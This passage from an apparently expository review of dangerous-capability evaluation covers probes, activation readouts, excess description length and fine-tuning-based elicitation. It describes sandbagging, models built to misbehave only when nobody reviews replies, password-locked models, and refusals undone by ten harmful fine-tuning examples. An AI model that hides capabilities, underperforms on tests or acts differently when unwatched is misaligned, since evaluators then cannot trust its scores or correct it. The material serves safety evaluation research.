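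Finally, the labelled examples may not resemble the cases that the probe is meant to detect. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) points out that many earlier studies tested truth probes on artificial statements instead of the models' own claims. Bajwa and Poesio trained their deception probes on short factual sentences, with a system prompt telling the model to be honest or deceptive. Three of the five probes perfectly separated held-out sentences of that kind, but the best of them reached an AUC of only 0.706 on a set of role-played lies. In a real evaluation, a probe with this weakness could give low readings on a model that was lying.

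A negative result carries weight when there is evidence that the same procedure would have found the information if it were there. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* gives a good example. The task was to judge a proposed final position for an ant moving around a grid, and the proposed positions gave no clue by themselves. On short paths, which the model could partly follow, the probe scored 0.70 and the model's output scored 0.59. On paths too long for the model to follow, the probe scored 0.58 and the output 0.54. Because the method had detected partial knowledge on the short paths, its near-failure on the long ones is decent evidence that the model lacked the knowledge.

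### Reading activations without hazard labels

Some internal methods, unlike supervised probes, don't need labelled examples from the hazardous domain. One such method, a vocabulary readout, converts the activations at a middle layer into scores for every word the model could produce. The simplest kind, the logit lens, applies the model's final step directly to these activations, as if the remaining layers did nothing. A Jacobian lens first multiplies the activations by a matrix, estimated from ordinary text, that approximates the effect of the remaining layers.

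A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Training it also requires no hazard labels. In both cases, though, an expert still has to decide afterwards which words or features indicate danger. A dictionary trained on one model may also fail on its successor. Tsatsos cites earlier work in which a base model's dictionary worked almost as well on the chat version of Mistral-7B as one trained on that version, but did poorly on an early Gemma model.

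In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a Jacobian lens to test whether two models that refuse equally well can differ internally. They used Alibaba's Qwen1.5 models at three sizes (0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights). At each size, they trained one copy to refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned another copy on 1,000 examples of compliance with such requests before giving it the same safety training. Both copies refused almost everything afterwards.

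For each of 800 harmful prompts, the researchers took the 20 highest-scoring words from the lens at four points in the model's reply and at many layers. A separate language model, given no information about which copy a word came from, labeled whether the word was a concrete hazard relevant to the prompt and what role it played. The final measure is the average number of words per list of 20 that named a harmful goal or a means of reaching it. Each pair of percentages in the table lists the copy without earlier harmful training first. The last column averages the eight hazard categories over three training runs.

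| Model size | Harmful requests met after safety training | After 200 new harmful examples | Extra hazard words per list of 20 in the exposed copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.2% and 0.4% | 18.5% and 25.4% | 0.07 |
| 4 billion | 0.2% and 0.0% | 32.9% and 44.8% | 0.11 |
| 7 billion | 0.1% and 0.0% | 43.3% and 47.3% | 0.07 |

The effect is small, about one extra hazard word for every 190 to 300 words listed, and at 7 billion weights it was reversed for computer crime and identity-based abuse. Its size depends heavily on the readout. In a single run at 4 billion weights, the difference was 0.12 with a lens fitted to each copy, 0.05 with the logit lens and 0.30 with one lens shared by both copies. At 0.5 billion weights, the logit lens showed no difference.

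Human annotators checked only part of the procedure. One annotator rated 700 pairs of prompts and words, and a second rated 100 of them. The first annotator confirmed 107 of the 110 words that the judging model had marked as concrete hazards. This is good evidence that those words were relevant, but nobody checked the roles, which the final measure also depends on.

The evidence suggests that the readout measures past exposure to harmful training rather than capability. The two copies began as the same model and differed only in whether they received that training, and Yang and colleagues say that comparing them tests whether this exposure can be decoded. In their examples, the lens shows "phishing" and "credentials" when the model refuses, but almost any language model has learned those words. A model can have them available without being able to write a convincing phishing email, let alone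 run a campaign. The later behavioural test did not measure capability directly either, because it counted whether a model complied, and a compliant answer can be wrong.

The readout may still predict how easily further training will undo a model's refusals. The exposed copies complied more after 200 new examples, but among the 7-billion-weight copies the gap was smaller than the variation between runs, and among the 4-billion-weight copies it had disappeared by 800 examples. Yang and colleagues describe a regression linking the readout to later compliance but don't report its coefficient, so the strength of the link is unknown. Running the same test on a model that had never seen the hazardous material would help settle whether the readout tracks knowledge at all.

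### Facts that models encode but do not state

The best evidence that models know more than they state comes from tests on harmless facts. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three open models of seven to nine billion weights on about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the correct one if the model hadn't produced it, and scored every answer in several ways. Some scores used only the model's output probabilities, including the probability of "True" when asked whether an answer was correct. Another came from a linear probe trained on different questions. They defined knowledge as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct answer scored higher.

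The probe beat every output-based score for all three models. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. The probe still ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above every wrong one. For 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above all the wrong ones even though the model had never given it in 1,000 attempts.

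In those cases the researchers had to supply the answer before the probe could recognise it. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a probe of this kind can confirm that a model distinguishes a correct fact from a wrong one, but it can't extract a fact that the evaluator doesn't have. A user couldn't easily extract it by asking repeatedly either. Using the probe to choose among the model's own 1,000 answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

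The same gap appears on multiple-choice questions, the format of the WMDP benchmark. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) compares two kinds of probe, one trained to predict the correct option and one trained to predict the option the model will choose. The probes for the correct option were consistently more accurate than the models' own answers. The probes for the model's choice were more accurate still, often above 90%, so the activations also carried the wrong answer the model was about to give.

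Some of this hidden knowledge may be detectable without a probe. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used prompts alone to test 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the passage that leads up to it. By that measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but they couldn't reliably recall 25% to 33% of all the facts without reasoning first. When allowed to reason, the models recalled 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they couldn't recall directly. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt or context may elicit knowledge that seems reachable only through a model's internals.

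It therefore makes sense to try better prompting before probing, since it takes far less work. Better prompting is harder to apply to hazardous knowledge, because the most effective prompt in the study was the text surrounding the fact. To use that prompt for a dangerous fact, an evaluator would have to find and handle the hazardous document itself.

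## Telling revealed capabilities from taught ones

Fine-tuning has its own problem with the material an evaluator brings to the test, because training examples contain information. Suppose a model scores 26% on hazardous-knowledge questions, an evaluator trains it on 500 similar questions with their answers, and it then scores 60% on questions it hasn't seen. The score is 60% whether the training revealed what the model already knew or taught it something new. (Several papers on this problem reserve the word "elicitation" for revealing.)

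Keeping the training facts separate from the test facts helps distinguish revealed capabilities from taught ones. If the training questions all concern bacteria and the test questions all concern viruses, the model can't have learned the test answers directly from the training questions. It may still have learned general background, or a habit such as choosing the longest option. In Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, training raised the scores of benign models too. Practical skills are harder to separate this way, because a worked example of one network attack teaches techniques that apply to the next.

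### Counting the bits a model absorbs

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how much a model takes from its training data. The method counts bits as description-length probing does, except that the receiver has a copy of the model and all the questions, but no answers. Sending each answer requires −log₂ *q* bits, where *q* is the probability the model gave it. Sender and receiver then train their copies on that answer in the same way, so the copies stay identical and the next answer usually requires slightly fewer bits.

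Excess description length (EDL) is

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* · *L*,

where ℓᵢ is the model's loss in bits on the *i*-th example just before it trains on that example, *n* is the number of examples, and *L* is the finished model's average loss on held-out examples of the same kind. The sum is the cost of sending the answers during the first pass through the data. The subtracted term is what the finished model would still have to pay for the same number of fresh examples. The difference is the information about the task that the model absorbed. An evaluator can calculate it from an ordinary training log and a test set.

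Two invented training runs illustrate how EDL behaves. In both, the model starts with a loss of 2.0 bits, equivalent to guessing among four options, and finishes with a test loss of 0.25 bits, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 84%. One model trains on four examples, with losses of 2.0, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 bits, so its EDL is 3.0 − 4 × 0.25 = 2 bits. The other trains on 100 examples, and its loss falls evenly from 2.0 to 0.25 bits. Its average loss is 1.125 bits, so its EDL is about 112.5 − 100 × 0.25 = 87.5 bits.

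Testing before and after training would give the same result for both models. But their EDLs differ by a factor of more than 40, which suggests that the four examples mostly showed the model what the task was, while the 100 examples supplied some of the content.

Dividing by the number of examples hides most of this difference, giving 0.5 bits per example in one run and 0.875 in the other. It is more useful to see how the per-example figure changes as the evaluator adds data. Another 96 examples would add almost nothing to the quick learner's total of 2 bits, so its per-example figure would fall to 0.02.

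Donoway and colleagues work out the pattern for a taught skill that consists of *K* separate facts, where the model learns each fact from a single example. If the examples come in random order and knowing a fact saves Δ bits on its question, the expected EDL per example is approximately

(*K*Δ / *n*) · [1 − (1 + *n*/*K*) e^(−*n*/*K*)].

The table applies this formula to 100 facts worth 2 bits each. The last column is for a model that already knows all 100 facts and needs one example to learn what kind of answer the evaluator wants.

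| Training examples | Bits per example, facts taught | Bits per example, facts already known |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| 180 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 400 | 0.45 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.002 |

When fine-tuning teaches a model new facts, the figure rises until the model has seen most of them, peaks at about 1.8 examples per fact, and then falls, whereas it falls from the start when the model already knows the facts. At ten examples, the model that already knows the facts has the higher figure, so a single measurement on a small dataset could lead to the wrong conclusion.

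A single example can reveal a skill by showing the model which of several things it should do. Donoway and colleagues give the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all reasonable replies until an example shows which kind is wanted. Similarly, if a model considers eight rules equally likely and only one predicts "yes" for some question, the answer "yes" identifies the rule and carries −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. A surprising yes-or-no label can therefore carry more than one bit, but the average over the possible labels can't exceed one bit. Donoway and colleagues are mistaken where they suggest otherwise.

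### Random labels and answer formats

EDL is meant to exclude training that teaches nothing general. Suppose an evaluator replaces the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions with coin tosses. The model can memorise them, but this doesn't help it predict new tosses. Its loss is about 1 bit on each label when it first sees it, and still about 1 bit per test label after training, so the EDL is 100 − 100 × 1 = 0. The EDL can also be negative, because a model that has memorised noise may become confidently wrong on new questions. If the final test loss rose to 1.5 bits per label, the EDL would be 100 − 100 × 1.5 = −50 bits, a sign that the training should have stopped earlier.

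Repeating a training run with shuffled answers is therefore an easy check. If the EDL stays well above zero, the model is learning something other than the link between questions and answers, such as how often each answer occurs or how replies should look.

The format of the training answers can distort the measurement considerably. If every answer reads "The answer is C" and the model would otherwise have written just "C", the extra words might add 10 bits of loss over the first few examples, before the model learns to predict them. That would raise the EDL of the four-example run from 2 bits to 12 without any change in the model's knowledge of the subject.

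The effect can be more misleading when the skill is taught. The model learns the format early, so EDL per example starts high, drops, and rises again only when the model begins to learn the content. An evaluator with a small dataset might see only the drop and conclude that the training had revealed the skill rather than taught it. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words that contain the answer. Evaluators can also teach the format beforehand, through instructions or examples in the prompt.

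Other weaknesses are harder to fix. EDL depends on the training procedure. For example, a learning rate that is too low keeps the early losses high, which can make a known skill look like a taught one. Comparisons are only fair if the evaluator uses the same procedure throughout. Results from a handful of examples are noisy and vary with the order of the examples. Donoway and colleagues analyse only supervised fine-tuning, so their account doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning.

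EDL is also an average over the whole task. Learning a rule that saves 2 bits on 1% of questions lowers the average loss by only 0.02 bits. If that 1% contained the one step of a dangerous procedure that the model lacked, training could teach that step and barely change the EDL. So a low EDL suggests that the model already had most of the skill, but not that it had every step.

### How little training a latent capability needs

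Donoway and colleagues summarise companion experiments on arithmetic and reasoning tasks, using models from three families with 1 to 14 billion weights. EDL fell steadily with dataset size for skills the models already had and rose at first for skills they lacked. It dropped to nearly zero when the researchers shuffled the labels. In the most persuasive experiment, the researchers first taught a model a skill such as multiplication. A task that had previously looked taught then looked revealed, and the information the model needed for it fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Because the researchers changed the model's prior knowledge themselves, this is good evidence that EDL responds to it.

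*Bits That Count* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, probably reports the same experiments at greater length. It finds that a few bits, often from a single example, can unlock a large share of a model's maximum performance when the skill is latent. Teaching a model a skill it lacks takes orders of magnitude more information to reach comparable performance. The tasks are all harmless and include reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. It is an open question how well the pattern would hold for something like a 20-hour network attack, where a model may have most of the necessary skills and lack a few.

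A cruder way to limit the information that training can add is to limit the number of parameters it may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway et al., NeurIPS 2025) measures the gap between a pretrained model's performance and its performance after full fine-tuning. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of that gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The share recovered followed an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the number of trained parameters grew, across several task types, model sizes and model families.

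A parameter stored at standard precision holds at most 32 bits, so 100 of them hold at most 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of plain text. That is too little space for a course in virology, or even much arithmetic, so whatever 100 parameters bring out must come mostly from the billions of weights that the training left unchanged. The 95% figure is weaker evidence, since 10,000 parameters could in principle hold 40 kilobytes, the length of a long article, although real training uses far less than the full capacity.

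Revealed and taught skills also differ in how many bits per trained parameter they need before limited training starts to fall behind full fine-tuning. Donoway and colleagues observed this at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for a revealed skill and at 1 bit or more for a taught one, but the thresholds still lack a theoretical explanation. A taught skill can still need more parameters in total because it takes more bits. A revealed skill that takes 2 bits would need 20 to 200 parameters, while a taught skill that takes 10,000 bits would need up to 10,000. A small adapter may therefore be enough to reveal a skill but too small to teach one, so a low score after such training is weak evidence of what an attacker with more resources could add.

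### Learning speed as a test for hidden behaviour

The same idea can help find behaviours that a model shows only in circumstances an auditor may not think to test. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) update only a random fraction of a model's trainable parameters, usually for 100 steps on a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour. A separate language model then rates how strongly the trained model shows the behaviour on new prompts. They divide this rating by the rating of a copy in which they trained every parameter. A result of 0.9 at 5% means that training 5% of the parameters brought out the behaviour 90% as strongly as training all of them.

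A score like this needs a comparison, so Kane and colleagues either run the same training on a similar model that they believe lacks the behaviour, or train the same model on examples of an unrelated behaviour.

In their most controlled experiment, they built five versions of Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model, that misbehave only when the system prompt indicates that nobody reviews the replies. One version agrees with bad reasoning, for example, and another ignores dangers the user has mentioned. Each version had a matching control that always behaves well. Ten existing attacks, which plant words at the start of the model's reply or recast the model as another character, exposed the hidden behaviour no more often in these models than in their controls. In all five pairs, training 5% of the parameters on 450 examples without the trigger brought out the behaviour more strongly in the model that had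 it than in its control.

With too few parameters, neither model learns anything, and with too many, both learn the behaviour and the difference disappears. Most behaviours showed the clearest gap at 3% to 10% of parameters, but leaving tasks unfinished needed 10% to 50%. An auditor who didn't know which models had the behaviour would have to try a range of fractions and decide how large a gap counts as evidence.

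Kane and colleagues also tested models from AuditBench, a collection of models that other researchers had built with hidden behaviours. They trained on examples only loosely related to each model's behaviour. The test separated all seven models from ordinary Qwen3-14B, most clearly at 10% to 20% of the adapter's parameters. However, Kane and colleagues had chosen these seven from 13 by keeping only the models that often showed their behaviour when given the right trigger. A real auditor couldn't exclude the six weaker cases.

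The remaining tests used behaviour that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress after repeated failures. Training 5% of its parameters gave a score of 0.89 for distress, compared with 0.00 for two control behaviours, answering in Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence. The 0.89 is the ratio of the model's distress rating after training 5% of parameters (35 out of 100) to its rating after full training (39). It overstates the effect of this training because the model already had a rating of 15 before any training, which would have given it a score of nearly 0.4. Counting only the increase in distress, training 5% of parameters recovered about 83% of what full training did, which is still far more than for the control behaviours.

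The result for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is easier to interpret because that model scored 1 or less on every behaviour at the start. Earlier researchers had found prompts that make it falsely claim to have run code. They had found none that make it lash out at the user or recommend hard drugs, despite about a million attempts for each. At 5% of parameters, the score was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. But safety training probably discourages angry outbursts and drug advice more strongly than false claims about code, and that might slow learning even when the measure adjusts for how far full training gets.

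The main limitation for testing dangerous capabilities is that the models were able to produce all of these behaviours. The test estimates how inclined a model is to do something, and a model that has never shown a behaviour may still be capable of it. Applying the method to hazardous skills would require examples of those skills and a model known to lack them. Kane and colleagues did not measure how often the test gives false alarms or misses a behaviour, and they did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit. An auditor must also suspect the behaviour in advance, and a positive result doesn't identify the trigger. Donoway also co-authored this study, so the research on learning speed comes from an overlapping group of people.

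### When the distinction changes the risk

Separating revealed skills from taught ones matters more or less depending on who can train the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable data can fine-tune it. Kane and colleagues note that such a person can bring out any behaviour directly, without the researchers' more limited method. An attacker gets a capable model whether training revealed the skill or taught it, so an evaluator should count both.

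Donoway and colleagues argue that people with few resources may be able to unlock a latent capability, while teaching a new one has a higher and more predictable information barrier. Many people could write four training examples, but someone who can write thousands of correct examples of a dangerous procedure probably needs little help from a model. Evaluators of open-weight models should therefore ask whether an attacker could obtain training data as good as their own. A fine-tuned score that relied on months of expert work may overstate what most attackers could achieve.

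When users can only send prompts to a model on its developer's servers, the risk comes from the capabilities the model already has. A skill that the evaluator's training added doesn't exist in the public version. But users can put a document into the prompt, and a model with web access can look things up, so missing facts are less of an obstacle than missing skills. Some developers also let customers fine-tune hosted models, which lets those customers do some of what an attacker with the weights could do, subject to any checks the developer makes on their data. Someone might also steal the weights.

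Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common ways to elicit a capability, which are prompting a helpful-only model, usually with supporting software, and fine-tuning on the dangerous task. For a hosted model, success through prompting is strong evidence that the model has the capability, provided that the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Fine-tuning can elicit abilities that prompting misses, but the score may include abilities that no user could elicit. That is acceptable if the developer wants a cautious estimate, but treating the score as an upper bound needs a separate argument.

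Mistaking a revealed skill for a taught one is worse than the reverse, because the developer may then release a dangerous model with weak safeguards. Developers also have a commercial reason to conclude that a high score was taught. It therefore seems reasonable to treat a rise in score after fine-tuning as revealed unless the developer can show otherwise, for instance by giving the same training to a comparable model that lacks the knowledge and getting a similar rise. O'Brien and colleagues built filtered models of this kind, but doing the same for a leading commercial model would mean training a second one from scratch, at great expense.

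## The argument that fine-tuning bounds what a model can do

When fine-tuning raises a model's score, the evaluator has to work out where the ability came from. If the score stays low, the evaluator needs further assumptions to conclude that the model can't do the task. That conclusion treats the score as an upper bound, a level of performance that the model won't exceed under stated conditions.

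### Why a success proves more than a failure

Suppose evaluators give a model a set of programming problems and try four ways of getting good answers. A plain prompt scores 12%, a more careful prompt 20%, a version with software tools 31% and fine-tuning 44%. The model, or a further-trained copy of it, can therefore solve at least 44% of the problems. A method that nobody has tried might reach 70%. If *s*(*e*) is the score under elicitation method *e*, *E* is the set of methods the evaluators tried, and *U* is the set of all methods that anyone might use, including those in *E*, then

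max *s*(*e*) over *E* ≤ max *s*(*e*) over *U*.

Each further attempt can raise the left-hand side but never lower it. To use 44% as an upper bound, the evaluators need a reason to think that the best method in *U* would beat it by no more than some margin *m*. If they try several new methods and none improves on 44%, that is some evidence for such a margin, but only for methods like the ones they tried.

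Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, trace the asymmetry to the meaning of "can". They suggest that most practitioners think a model can do something if it does so reliably under some set of background conditions, such as a prompt and a way of sampling answers. Reliable success under one set of conditions is therefore enough to establish the capability, but failure under one set does not rule it out, because the model might succeed under another.

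Even a correct answer can be a coincidence. Harding and Sharadin describe a model instructed to answer 57 whatever the question. It gets 23 + 34 right without adding anything, but it still answers 57 when 23 is changed to 24. They therefore count an output as an attempt at a task only if it changes when the relevant part of the question changes and stays the same when only the wording does. On their account, a model has a capability if, in some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it attempts the task.

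On this account, an evaluator should also discard outputs that aren't attempts before calculating a success rate. It is easy to discard refusals but not a sandbagging model's wrong answers. Harding and Sharadin accept that a test based only on behaviour will sometimes be inadequate and that researchers may have to look inside the model.

They also identify a model by its architecture and weights, so a fine-tuned copy is strictly a different model. If the copy succeeds after very little training compared with the original run, that is indirect evidence that the original already had the ability. By the same reasoning, a failed training run shows that one route from the original model to a more capable one didn't work. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) treats possessing a capability as separate from whether fine-tuning on a comparatively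 tiny dataset can turn it into correct answers. In its idealised definition, a model possesses a capability if a linear readout at some layer recovers the right output for every relevant input. Possession in this sense is close to decodability, and a model can have a capability that fine-tuning fails to bring out.

Inability is also a matter of degree. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines incapability on a task as a negligible probability of generating a correct solution, and sorts tasks by whether a model can solve them within a computing budget. The budget matters because no finite number of attempts can show that the probability is zero. If a model fails 100 independent attempts, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 3%. A model with a 1% success rate would fail all 100 attempts 37% of the time, but someone who could make 500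 attempts and recognise a success would almost certainly get a correct solution.

### Bounding people and bounding the model

An evaluator also has to decide whose performance to bound. Redwood Research distinguishes two kinds of elicitation that use similar techniques for different purposes. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what a person could achieve by prompting the model, training it or building software around it. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what the model itself might do if real use brings out behaviour that the evaluation did not. In both cases the evaluator replaces the real threat with a stand-in that should be at least as dangerous.

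If a company uses a model to write its software, a human-bounding test would have a skilled team try to write malware with the model's help. A generalization-bounding test would have evaluators estimate how many deliberate security holes the model might put into the company's own code, assuming that it may be better at this than it has appeared.

Assessing the human kind is mostly a matter of comparing labour and skill. Redwood Research gives the example of a red team, a group that plays the attacker, of 100 full-time contractors. Such a team probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might try to use the model, and its members are likely to be more skilled. It is much smaller than the worldwide community that improves open models, but that community publishes its methods, so the team can, and must, use them too. The UK's AI Security Institute warns that evaluators who leave out techniques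 such as software that guides the model through repeated attempts, or groups of model copies that criticise one another's work, may significantly underestimate what skilled or malicious users could achieve. The comparison also depends on which adversary is chosen, because a government weapons programme could outspend and outstaff any red team of this size.

The comparison holds only for what Redwood Research calls a stationary deployment, in which the model and its surroundings don't change. When methods improve, a developer can repeat the evaluation and respond if the model is still secure on its own servers. It can't do this for published weights, and Redwood Research doubts that a developer could construct a stand-in for the whole machine-learning research community. Theft has much the same effect, because a thief can keep the weights for two years and then apply methods that didn't exist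 at the time of the test.

A larger red team doesn't establish what the model might do by itself, because the model may perform differently for the red team than in ordinary use. The developer needs an argument about training to establish that.

### The premises of the argument

Developers would use the result in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) shows how this could work for cyberattacks. It identifies ways a model could cause harm, derives proxy tasks that stand in for the real attacks, and uses the test results to argue that the model lacks the dangerous capability. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the standard structure of such inability arguments. Tests must show that the models fail the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning. The argument also requires two claims that this test result does not establish,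 that fine-tuning reliably elicits the capabilities the tasks require and that the models will remain incapable as they learn or change during deployment.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) also notes that dangerous-capability evaluations assume the model is doing its best. It describes an indirect alternative, in which the developer shows that the model lacks some skill the dangerous action requires. This test can take less work, but it relies on the same assumption, since a model could hide that skill too.

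Redwood Research breaks down the claim that fine-tuning reliably elicits capabilities. The evaluator trains the model on one set of tasks and measures it on another, and the argument needs three premises:

1. A model that would underperform on the test tasks would also underperform on the training tasks.
2. The training signal penalises underperformance, through a higher loss or a lower reward.
3. Training removes the underperformance that the signal penalises, and the improvement carries over to the test tasks.

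If all three hold, the score after training should be close to what the model would achieve in deployment.

A developer doesn't need this argument if it can show that the model isn't sandbagging. Prompting a helpful-only model would then be enough. Ordinary training towards helpfulness probably removes a general reluctance to do harm, because that reluctance shows up on many kinds of task, but it is much less likely to remove underperformance confined to a few important ones. Redwood Research suggests checking whether the model can work out why sandbagging would be useful, whether its scores depart from the trend of earlier models, and whether it fails easy problems while solving hard ones. The last two checks work only where evaluators know what scores to expect, which they often don't for unusual skills. When its post appeared, Redwood Research thought that models were barely capable of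 working out why sandbagging would be useful. That can't be assumed to hold for later models, so a developer would have to test each new one.

### When training misses the relevant tasks

It is easiest to argue that a model would underperform in training as well as in the test when the evaluator randomly splits one large pool of tasks between the two. But dangerous tasks are scarce. Redwood Research imagines a developer with ten, five for training and five for testing. If the model underperforms on only one task, that task has a 50% chance of being in the test half, in which case the model is never trained on it. If it underperforms on two, the chance that both are in the test half is still 22%.

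A bigger pool reduces the problem. If the model underperforms on 1% of tasks, a random training set of 50 will contain none of them 60% of the time, while a set of 300 will miss them only 5% of the time. Where the pool can't grow, Redwood Research says the developer should assess directly whether the model might hold back in training, instead of relying on random division. That is sensible, but the argument then depends on a judgement about the model's behaviour that fine-tuning was supposed to make unnecessary.

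The evaluator may also have made the training tasks different from the test tasks on purpose, to avoid teaching the model the answers. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that must behave differently when a particular date appears in its prompt. Even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could probably learn this from examples, so an evaluator would learn little by training on the test task. But the more the training tasks differ from the test tasks, the more easily a model could underperform only on the test. An evaluator with enough time can run the evaluation with both closely matched and different training tasks, and use the closely matched result as the more cautious figure.

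Even when the training and test tasks match, supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict the next word of an answer that a person wrote, while in the test the model continues its own writing. A model might therefore predict good answers well and still write poor ones. Redwood Research suggests watching for a growing gap between these two abilities, or building training examples by inserting human completions into the model's own text at irregular points.

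### When the training signal asks for too little

A model that imitates its demonstrators perfectly performs only as well as they do. If the demonstrators solve 60% of a set of problems and the model could solve 80%, supervised fine-tuning will pull the model towards 60%, and a better answer that looks unlike a demonstration may increase the model's loss. Human graders have a similar limitation, because they can't reward an answer for being better if they can't tell that it is.

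The reply is that people can spend much longer on each task than the model does. Redwood Research points out that a person could spend a week writing or assessing something that a model produces in five minutes, which is almost 500 times as long in working hours. If a computer can check the answer, for example by running a program, the grader doesn't need to be as capable as the model. These replies probably work for most tasks on which models and skilled people are roughly comparable. They fail for a model far beyond human ability, and sooner for particular skills at which a model has an advantage. For example, a model trained on much of the internet might recognise who runs an anonymous account from the writing style, and a tester in a hurry wouldn't think to demonstrate that.

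The demonstrators may also be skilled but work in a way that doesn't suit the model. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants, according to Redwood Research. Training those agents to work as people do could make them worse. An earlier program that learned to play the Atari game Q*bert by trial and error found a bug that gave it far more points than ordinary play. Fine-tuning that program on recordings of expert players would have shown whether it could play like them, not whether it could get a high score.

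For most risk assessments, it doesn't matter how a model gets a result, so an evaluator should want any method that works. Reinforcement learning doesn't depend on human demonstrations, but it reveals only what a model tries. Evaluators should therefore look widely for possible strategies and treat a low score with caution when there are too many to search.

### When training doesn't remove the problem

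Good demonstrations are expensive, and an evaluator who has only a handful may worry that they are too few to change the model. Redwood Research has a fairly strong reply, which is that underperforming on a certain kind of task is a simple rule, and a model shouldn't need many examples to lose it. The best comparison is with refusals. *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that a model trained to refuse can resist many prompts, but that fine-tuning on just ten harmful examples undoes the refusals. *The Elicitation Game* tested several methods on password-locked models and found that fine-tuning worked best.

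Redwood Research also suggests more generally that if only a few cues distinguish the evaluation from real use, the two situations differ by little information, so training should need few examples to make the model behave in one as it does in the other. This fits the finding that a few bits can unlock a latent skill, but Redwood Research calls it only a plausible account of what training does. The comparison with refusals is also limited, because every harmful example in the training set contradicts a habit of refusing. But if a model underperforms on one task in a hundred, 99 of every 100 examples do nothing to correct it, and the average loss hardly changes if the habit survives.

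Rare underperformance matters little if the developer cares about the average score, but it matters a lot if success on any one of several hundred tasks would be dangerous. Developers usually allow for imprecise elicitation with a safety margin, setting their threshold well below the dangerous level. A margin of ten percentage points on the average does not protect against a model that is excellent at one dangerous task and poor at the rest. To detect such a model, the developer would need to examine each important task separately and train on more examples of it.

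The objection with the weakest reply is that a model may acquire abilities while it works. If a future model updated an internal state as it worked, and had learned from tasks lasting days how to improve with experience, it might keep improving for a month without ever having trained on a month-long task. Methods for training such models tend to fail over long sequences, so a developer might be unable to elicit the ability by training even though the model has it. Redwood Research gives no remedy and adds that stress tests like those on password-locked models wouldn't help either, because nobody would have observed the model's best performance.

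A milder version of the problem already exists, because a short test would have missed much of what the Astra models did in their long runs on AISI's hardened network. Evaluators can measure performance over increasingly long runs and project the trend, but a test of month-long learning takes at least a month, so external evaluators who have a week with a model can't run it.

### The claim that survives

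Some of these objections have good replies for present models, and others depend on the task. What an evaluator can defend is a conditional claim of this form:

*As of the date of the test, in the stated deployment, there is at most a 5% chance that anyone with no more than the stated data, computing and methods could get this model to score above* S + m *on tasks of the stated kind.*

*S* is the best score the evaluators obtained, and *m* is the margin for imperfect elicitation. The 5% is an example, and the developer would have to justify the figure. The table gives the details the claim needs.

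| Condition | What the evaluator should state | What would make the claim out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The number, source and quality of the training examples, and how closely they match the test | Someone obtains more examples or better ones |
| Compute | The training budget, the length of each attempt and the number of attempts | Someone spends more on training or on repeated attempts |
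| Date | The prompting, software and training methods available | Better methods appear |
| Deployment | Who can use or modify the model, with what tools and for how long | Weights leak, or the developer adds tools, memory or customer fine-tuning |

If the claim is about what people could do with the model, it rests on the comparison between the evaluators and the likely adversaries. If it is about the model's own behaviour, it also needs the three premises about training, with evidence that each holds for the tasks in question.

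The claim is probabilistic because nobody can test every method. A contributor to the online discussion *Why are you sure that effective "evals" can exist even in principle?* similarly distinguishes strict guarantees, which would have to hold whatever methods people invent later, from predictions of a likely range. The contributor thinks only the predictions are achievable, and proposes treating a model differently once the range's 95% upper bound crosses a chosen capability level.

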